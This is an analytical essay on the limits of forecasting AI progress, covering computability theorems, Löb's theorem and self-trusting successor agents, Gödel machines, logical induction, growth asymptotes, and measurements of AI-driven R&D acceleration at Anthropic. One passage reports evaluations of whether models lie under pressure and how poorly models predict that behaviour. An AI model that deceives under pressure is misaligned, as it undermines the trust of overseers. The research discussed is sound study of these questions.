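Neither theorem is about intelligence. The program that searches for Fermat's numbers is only a few lines long, yet for centuries nobody could have said for certain whether it would stop. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that forecasting will become impossible when machines surpass people.

### When running the program is the only way

Real computers have finite memories, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A computer that receives no new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, you could find out which by running it. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

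A more practical limit comes from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It implies that no general method can predict programs' answers much faster than running them. A version of Contrary with a time limit shows why. Suppose a forecasting program needed at most a million steps to predict the yes-or-no answer that any program would give within two million steps. Contrary could run the forecasting program on itself and give the opposite answer in a little over a million steps, so the forecast would again be wrong.

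Many computations do have shortcuts. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes about a million steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, and he thinks irreducible processes are common in nature. The theorem shows that some computations can't be shortened much, but proving this about a particular natural process is usually very hard.

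To predict every detail of an irreducible process, a forecaster needs about as much computing power as the process itself uses. People would have far less computing power than a superintelligence, but they might still predict its large-scale behaviour. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. They found that some irreducible automata become predictable if one ignores small-scale details.

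Energy is an example of a predictable total. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that perfectly elastic balls, bouncing off one another and off fixed walls, could in principle carry out any computation. Predicting where one ball will be can therefore be as hard as doing the computation. But the balls' total energy never changes, so you can forecast it for any date.

Totals can be as hard to predict as details, though. Suppose that when one ball reaches a certain spot, a gate opens and half of the other balls roll off the table. To forecast how many balls will remain, you have to predict where that one ball will go. Similarly, if a small accident during training determined an AI's goal, forecasting the AI's overall effect on the world could require predicting that accident.

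### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can foresee the course of history, whether or not machines are involved. He set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
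3. Therefore, we can't predict the future course of human history.

The second premise rests on the idea that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who wrote down general relativity in 1900 would have made Einstein's discovery rather than predicted it. Popper also argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results. To give tomorrow's result today, a machine would have to finish the calculation today.

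This argument is convincing about what people will discover, but it doesn't rule out forecasting how fast they will discover it. The editor of a mathematics journal doesn't know next year's theorems, but she can estimate how many pages they will fill. A health ministry can plan for a vaccine without knowing how it will work. Models of an intelligence explosion similarly estimate how fast software will improve without describing the improvements.

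Popper's conclusion is also too strong if it means that we can know nothing about the course of history. If knowledge influences history without fully determining it, other influences may be easier to foresee. Popper allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He was mainly attacking the belief that history follows laws we could use to predict its future course.

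His argument applied just as much in 1900 as it does now, so it can't show that superintelligence creates a special barrier to forecasting. Faster discovery could still make forecasts go out of date sooner. Suppose new discoveries usually make a certain kind of forecast useless after ten years. If fifty years of discoveries arrived in one year, such a forecast would last about ten weeks.

### How much Yampolskiy's proof establishes

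Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can always predict a smarter mind doesn't use any of these theorems, but he presents Rice's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility as closely related results. They add little to his case, because they apply equally to very stupid programs. He also quotes a claim that Turing and Alonzo Church showed it is impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. For some properties, the reverse is closer to the truth. A proof can sometimes show that a program will never stop, but running the program can't, because it might stop at the next step.

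The published version of his paper has the more careful subtitle "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", as listed in the references of *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). The word "all" matters because the proof shows only that some predictions must fail.

Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by how much an observer's beliefs change when she sees what the system does. A coin toss that lands heads may be unpredictable, but by this measure it isn't very surprising, because it teaches her little. He suggests as a rough guide that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system, but this doesn't follow from the proof.

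He also concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow either, because people can sometimes guarantee a limit on a system without predicting what it will do within that limit. For example, you can be sure that a pocket calculator can't send an email even if you don't know what it will display. Complete certainty about safety may still be unattainable for AI, but it is also unattainable for bridges, which have no intelligence.

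### Whether a system can trust its successor

An AI that designs its own successor has to forecast too. Suppose it takes only actions it can prove are safe, and it is building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general principle that any action the successor proves to be safe is safe.

This principle sounds harmless, but the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that it causes trouble. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if I can prove A, then A is true", it can already prove A. The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency:

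1. Suppose that a system T proves "if T proves A, then A is true".
2. Add the axiom "A is false" to make a new system, U. Since A is false in U, U proves that T does not prove A.
3. If T doesn't prove A, then adding "A is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. U can follow this reasoning, so U proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent.
5. Adding "A is false" to T therefore causes a contradiction, which means that T proves A.

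*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". An AI can trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it can already prove this itself. It would have to do the successor's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this the Löbian obstacle. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a pattern that repeats like tiles. One way around the obstacle is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms. In the sequence T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on, each system adds an axiom stating that the previous one is consistent, so an AI that uses T(50) can vouch for one that uses T(49). But the AIs run out of weaker systems after fifty generations. *Paradoxes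 of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions that avoid this decline. Each agent in an endless sequence can justify starting the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

The difficulty also arises outside AI design. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way. Many models in game theory and philosophy use these logics. The paper proposes two replacements.

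Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketches some first results. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't choose to modify that version when given the chance. One result is that an agent that plans its response to every possible situation in advance gains nothing from modifying itself, provided that the world rewards only its behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no powerful agent could plan everything in advance. They want results in which an agent trusts its successor for general reasons, without foreseeing what the successor will do.

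### A machine that waits for proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its goal and any known facts about its environment. It makes a change when it proves that doing so now would bring higher expected utility than leaving its code alone. It can rewrite any part of its software, including the program that searches for proofs.

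When the machine leaves its code alone, it continues to search for better changes. Suppose one change would raise its expected score from 100 to 110, but another hour of searching would lead to a change worth 130, less 5 points for the extra search. Waiting would then give an expected score of 125, so if the machine's axioms are true, it can't prove that it should make the first change now. Schmidhuber therefore calls every change the machine makes globally optimal, relative to its axioms and its resources. An outsider could forecast that each change would serve the machine's goal without knowing what any of the changes would be.

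The machine has to ignore improvements that it can't prove are useful. Schmidhuber wasn't worried by this, because he thought that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often adopt improvements without proofs. If a new version of a program runs twice as fast on a thousand typical inputs, most engineers will use it.

According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems have given up such proofs and rely on statistical estimates and tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) describes AI agents that edit their own code, producing a branching tree of versions. The system estimates which branches will lead to the best later versions. A version's own test score isn't enough for this, because an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements, as *What Improves, Who Drives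 It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out. Forecasters who rely on test scores could likewise mistake better task performance for a greater ability to self-improve.

### Sensible odds on unproved statements

A forecaster who knows a whole program can still be uncertain about its output if she hasn't had time to run it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this case, because it requires her to be at least as confident of a statement's logical consequences as of the statement itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from basic mathematics, so before calculating anything she would have to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

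*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a solution that treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The paper calls a reasoner a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on losses could make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

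Suppose a reasoner kept pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for later and later digits, where each share pays $1 if the claim is true. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader could sell a share in each claim and make an average profit of 20 cents per share. A trader can't keep exploiting a logical inductor this way, so the inductor's prices settle near 10 cents unless there is a quick way to guess the digits.

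Given a suitable sequence of programs that never stop, a logical inductor also learns to assign almost no probability to their stopping within any time limit that a program can calculate. This is true even if its axioms can't prove that the programs run forever.

A logical inductor can cope with a version of Contrary. Suppose that each day it considers a new program, which will stop if the inductor's probability that it will stop is below 80% that day, and otherwise run forever. If the price, which represents that probability, were clearly below 80 cents, the program would be certain to stop and traders would buy. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents and that no fast method can find a bias in it. A forecaster who gives probabilities can therefore remain reasonable in a situation where Oracle was bound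 to be wrong because it had to answer yes or no.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later judgement. On the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 70%, it now gives that statement a probability of roughly 70% or more. This is a probabilistic version of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proof systems.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that might be. Their result shows that sensible forecasts of computations that nobody has finished are logically possible, but it doesn't provide a usable method of making them.

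### Language models forecasting themselves

Researchers have also tested how well existing AI systems predict their own behaviour. In one task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a language model has to predict the first, second or third word of an answer it hasn't yet given. In another, it has to predict the probabilities it would give two actions after reasoning step by step about an ethical dilemma. The second task requires a shortcut, since the model has to predict where its reasoning would lead without doing the reasoning.

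*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations, on matters such as whether a model would lie under pressure. The correlation was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no linear relationship. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. But when the models were shown the same items and asked about capable AI agents in general, their answers predicted their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models seemed to be using general knowledge about AI, which an outside forecaster could also have.

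*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets earlier experiments as showing that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but not that they are aware of their own processing. Researchers had trained some of those models to predict themselves, which may explain part of the difference. When Blandfort and Pawar tried such training, it improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict. Nobody intended that change, whereas Contrary was designed to make its forecast wrong.

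Zhang and colleagues conclude from a review of the evidence that current models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable knowledge of themselves. They conjecture that an AI needs a complete description of itself to keep improving without human help. Their supporting theorem assumes that nobody gives the AI its own code. An AI company could supply that code, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the AI then wouldn't need to produce its own description. The AI could test a proposed change by running the new version for a limited time, which is how they get around Rice's theorem, but the test can't show what the new version would do after that time.

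## Whether growth could become truly discontinuous

A forecaster who extends a curve of past AI progress has a similar problem, because data from a limited period can't show how growth will continue afterwards. The most extreme possibility is a vertical asymptote, a date at which the quantity being modeled goes to infinity. Ord worked out what would produce an asymptote and concluded that reaching one is harder than recent economic models suggest.

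### Equations that reach infinity

Many models of recursive self-improvement use the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is an AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k is a constant. The growth exponent, p, determines how much faster a more capable AI improves. Suppose that A starts at 1 and improves at first by 0.1 a year, which makes k equal to 0.1.

| p | Type of growth | A after 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years | After 20 years |
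|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 3 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | 100 | No value, because A reached infinity at 10 years |

When p is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so its percentage growth stays the same. When p is 2, an AI that is twice as capable improves four times as fast, and its capability A after t years is 1/(1 − 0.1t). For any p above 1, A grows without limit within a finite time.

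Ord shows how economists' usual assumptions can produce such a value. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Because they duplicate some work, their combined output rises only by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. New ideas also become harder to find, at a rate set by β. Together, these give p = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, p is 1.3. In this model, p is above 1 exactly when r, the returns to software research, is above 1.

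Real progress may not follow a power of A, so Ord considers any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for every level from the starting point A₀ upwards gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) is always positive and this integral has a finite value, there is an asymptote at t*.

You can see the difference by timing each doubling. Suppose A starts at 2. If f(A) is A², the first doubling takes a quarter of a year, the next an eighth and the next a sixteenth, so A reaches infinity within half a year. If f(A) is A, every doubling takes 0.69 years and A never reaches infinity. If f(A) is A log A, which is between these cases, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. The doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time has no limit. A would double more than a thousand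 times in seven years and eventually overtake every exponential, but it would remain finite at all times.

Ord thinks growth could be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite if AI researchers learned from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, often associated with the singularity, preferred an equation of this kind because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

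This intermediate kind of growth is rare in equations like these, because even a p of 1.001 produces an asymptote. But if A starts at 1 and k is 1, that asymptote is a thousand years away. So you can't tell just from a model having an asymptote whether anything dramatic will happen soon.

### Improvement in rounds

These equations assume that every gain immediately speeds up the next one, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps. The steps in AI development can last months or years, since researchers have to design, train and test a system before it can help to build the next.

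Ord's main result is that this delay makes an asymptote much harder to reach. Suppose an AI's capability, A, starts at 1 and the AI adds A² to it once a year. The yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If the improvement were continuous, A would reach infinity after one year. With yearly rounds it never does, because only finitely many rounds have happened by any date and each adds a finite amount.

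An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. The time each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time, has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they all fit into one year. Solomonoff's computers, which halve their design time with each round, meet this condition.

If the nth round instead takes 1/n years, the first four take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. The third and fourth terms add up to more than a half, as do the next four, the eight after that, and so on. About 12,000 rounds would fit into the first ten years, by which time each would take less than 45 minutes, but the number completed in any finite time would still be finite. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a similar conclusion about computers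 that design faster computers. Their speed would grow without limit within a finite time if the nth generation were n² times as fast as the first, but not if it were only n times as fast.

Capability must also grow without limit, but the gains don't have to get bigger. Two examples based on Ord's show how little the size of the gains matters:

- In the first, A starts at 1, each round multiplies it by 2^A, and the nth round takes 1/n years. After four rounds and about two years, A is a number with 620 digits, but there is no asymptote.
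- In the second, A starts at 0, the nth round adds only 1/n to it, and the round takes 1/n^1.01 years. A needs nearly ten years to reach 10, but it goes to infinity after about 101 years.

Forecasters who tracked only capability's doubling time would go wrong here. In the example with yearly rounds, A doubles about every 34 days during the fifth year and about every 17 days during the sixth. A straight line through those two figures would put the doubling time at zero, and A at infinity, during the seventh year. Models that add up an endless series of shrinking doublings also assume that the doubling time can fall to zero, so the dates they give for infinity depend on rounds being able to become as short as necessary.

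Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to print computer chips can take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but there is only so much to gain from doing that while the model itself stays the same. He suggests that an intelligence explosion might have four phases:

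1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches an upper limit and growth dies away.

A forecast made in the second phase could be accurate for years and then fail badly. Suppose that each round improves an AI by 10%, that the first round takes six months, and that each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. After 50 months and 17 rounds, the AI is five times as capable as it was at the start. A forecaster who assumed that the rounds would keep getting shorter would expect its capability to become infinite at month 60. But only ten more rounds happen by then, which makes the AI about 13 times as capable as at the start.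 The forecaster was still right to expect very rapid progress, because the AI's capability now triples each year, compared with growth of 21% a year at the beginning.

The upper limit in the fourth phase is also hard to place. An explosion might stop before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, though some discussions assume it wouldn't. Ord lists several earlier stopping points, such as the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network or the limits of the available training data. Two explosions could therefore end at quite different levels, and a forecaster can't assume that the result would be an almost perfect reasoner.

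### When the infinity is in the measure

A measured quantity can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One measure of reliability is the average number of tasks a system completes per mistake. A system that gets 99% of tasks right averages one mistake per 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right averages one per 1,000. If the second system improves by a tenth of a percentage point, it makes no mistakes, and the measure goes to infinity.

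Ord compares this with the first mathematical description of a black hole, which Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916. It contained infinities at the centre and at the event horizon. The one at the centre remains in any coordinates, but physicists took decades to establish that the one at the event horizon came from the coordinates Schwarzschild had used and disappears in others.

The task lengths METR uses to track AI have the same weakness, because an infinite length would mean only perfect reliability on a fairly narrow range of work. Efficiency may also have this weakness, because even with unlimited computing power, present methods might not produce an AI that is good at work that programs can't score. Much of the recent progress has relied on automatic scoring during training.

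Other changes of measure don't matter here. A logarithmic scale can make exponential progress look linear, as chess ratings do, but it can't remove an asymptote, because if A goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

### What growth data can establish

Suppose that an AI's capability, A, grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Anyone who assumed that A grows at a rate proportional to some power of A would conclude that it was approaching an asymptote, a date at which it would become infinite. Ord points out that if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It would grow about 1,300-fold in the first year but never reach infinity.

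More months of data wouldn't settle the question, because an asymptote depends on how growth behaves at every level of capability, including levels that no AI has reached. Two curves can match up to today and diverge afterwards, so a forecaster has to assume something about the shape of the curve or find a reason to expect it. Ord still counts faster-than-exponential growth as some evidence for an explosion. He would also look at how far and how quickly generation times can fall, and suggests that governments could require AI companies to report them. This is sensible, because a company can record how long it takes to train and test a model without deciding how to measure intelligence.

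AI progress could be fast even without an asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, the curve would keep its old shape, but ten years of progress at the old rate would happen every year. For the first few years, governments would have as little time to respond as they would if the curve were heading for infinity.

### Infinity on Friday 13 November 2026

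One model with an asymptote has already passed its date, the population curve that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in November 1960:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Von Foerster reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate against natural hazards, so a larger population might grow at a faster percentage rate. This corresponds to a p of about 2 in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. He and his colleagues fitted the formula to 24 population estimates covering nearly 2,000 years, with a typical error of about 7%.

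The formula went to infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The choice of Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Von Foerster didn't expect the population to become infinite, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported when the paper appeared. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that he expected some social, biological or ecological control to keep the population within bounds.

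The equation did well for over thirty years. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a paper in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993, although Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. But by then the population was already growing by only about 1.5% a year, while the formula required about 3%. The population was still ahead because it had grown faster in the 1960s than the formula required.

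After that, the formula's predictions and the actual population quickly diverged. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), the formula gave more than 25 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The population was about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026, based on a figure published a month earlier in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

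Demographers had objected at once that the population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes. But the formula's doubling time didn't fall below nine months until 2025. The formula had failed about thirty years earlier because people chose to have fewer children, which Cohen says von Foerster hadn't allowed for. So a physical limit can show that a curve must end without giving a good estimate of when.

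The long record also made the date look more certain than it was. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the blog post *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with its asymptote around 2100 fits the population figures reasonably well too.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the old pattern. In his model, more people produce more technology, and better technology supports more people. This loop broke when greater wealth no longer led to larger families. AI companies can copy their AI researchers whenever they have enough chips, so this limit on growth wouldn't affect them. But von Foerster couldn't have found that limit in his data in 1960, and another limit could be just as hard to find in records of AI progress.

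### Jumps in the history of technology

Growth can be discontinuous without becoming infinite. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in that time, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years as discontinuities and called those of at least 100 years large.

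In 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Many of the trends before the jumps were too noisy to extrapolate with confidence. The researchers judged 20 of the jumps to be clear breaks with the past, and 14 of those were large. These 14 jumps came from ten events, including the following six.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
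| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,100 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
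| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | About 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and clear jump. This overstates the rate for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The two AI trends they studied, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, had no jump of even ten years' worth of progress.

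Jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for product features and 0.7 for everything else. A single feature can be misleading. The first telegraph cable, for example, took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, so one longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

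The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* comes from assuming that ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the sizes of British warships fitted a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and measured against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep following that curve. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and Grace thinks no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

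By this measure, an intelligence explosion might not count as even a moderate jump. If ten years of AI progress happened in one year, AI would be nine years ahead of its old trend. If companies released a new model every three months during that year, each would be a little over two years ahead of what people expected after the previous one. A record of sudden jumps is therefore poor evidence about how likely an explosion is. Changes in the rate of progress may be better evidence. Grace found relatively sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one came at the same time as a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation, but if it holds generally, a sudden jump in AI would give people reason to expect faster progress soon afterwards.

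Some of these jumps were easier to foresee than others. By Grace's rough calculation, a missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey must reach at least 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, so anyone who followed both trends could have predicted that the speed record would jump when a rocket first had the range. The jump in superconductors was harder to foresee, because physicists understood their best theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, yet in 1987 the new ceramic was superconducting at more than 90 kelvin.

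## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR published measurements from inside the companies that build the leading models. People have used them to argue for three different claims: that AI is doing more of the work of AI research, that the research is going faster, and that each round of improvement is speeding up the next. Only the last of these effects can produce an intelligence explosion. The table gives invented figures for three companies that each double their software's efficiency three times with no change in staff or chips.

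| How AI affects research | AI's share of the work during each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over work that wasn't holding research up | 1%, 26%, 50% | 12, 12, 12 |
| AI makes research twice as fast, once | 1%, 26%, 26% | 12, 6, 6 |
| Each round speeds up the next | 1%, 26%, 50% | 12, 6, 3 |

After two doublings, nobody could tell from these figures whether a company had sped up once or was heading for an explosion.

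### More work and more code

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much of a lab's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a piece of work if people give it only high-level supervision.

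AI's share of research projects can rise a lot without research going much faster. Suppose that people lead 99 of the projects completed each month and AI leads one. If AI then leads 35 a month and people still lead 99, AI's share has risen from 1% to 26%. Whether research has sped up depends on how much the 34 additional projects were worth.

Counting code raises the same difficulty. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what it would mean for research, using a standard formula from economics:

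research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI helped them, which Kwa puts at about half. If AI multiplies the code by eight and helps with nothing else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa found that the answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. It is lower if the new code is worth less than the old. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people now ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and some colleagues disagreed with it.

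Longer code alone could lower the estimate considerably. In a METR experiment in early 2025, ten programmers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (with a range of 1.22 to 2.57) on tasks for which they could use AI. If the same ratio applied at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would amount to about 4.4 times as much useful code, and the formula would give a gain of 2.1 instead of 2.83. Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger, because code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level after AI was already writing most of it. But Narayanan observes that companies release software only moderately faster even when AI writes nearly all their code, which is another reason to suspect that 2.83 is too high.

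Surveys of how much AI helps people give similarly uncertain estimates. In METR's May survey (2026), participants reported that AI tools made them a median of three times as fast and increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. Even the lower figures may be too high. Kwa notes that programmers in the 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they weren't used to working with it.

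### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Measuring how quickly the models improve is a better way to find out whether research has become faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took this approach. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores (including those of unreleased Anthropic models), computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR staff use Claude for free.

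The main published measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which puts models' scores on many tests onto one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

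This applies to well-specified tasks, and better scores on those may not mean equal progress on messier work. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure. More seriously, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check how much that evidence adds to the published scores.

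Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, although it presented them differently. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

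Research at Anthropic has probably become faster, though by an uncertain amount. People were still essential to it in October. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

### What else could have doubled the pace

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't responsible. Hiring could explain the change only if it had sped up, because the old trend would already include the effect of staff growing at a steady rate.

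Increased computing power for experiments is a stronger candidate for explaining the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI helps researchers produce more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If labour and computing both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The extra computing is partly an effect of AI, since AI made it worth buying. But a loop that needs more chips every time would be slower than one that needs only better software, and governments could limit the chip-dependent loop by restricting chips.

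Another possibility is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method that other companies already had. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out, in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment, that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index also became about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI had just started training models on a large scale to reason step by step, and AI agents weren't yet good enough at coding to be the cause. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, about when one might expect if the same kind of training had helped both. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's faster pace should now stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did.

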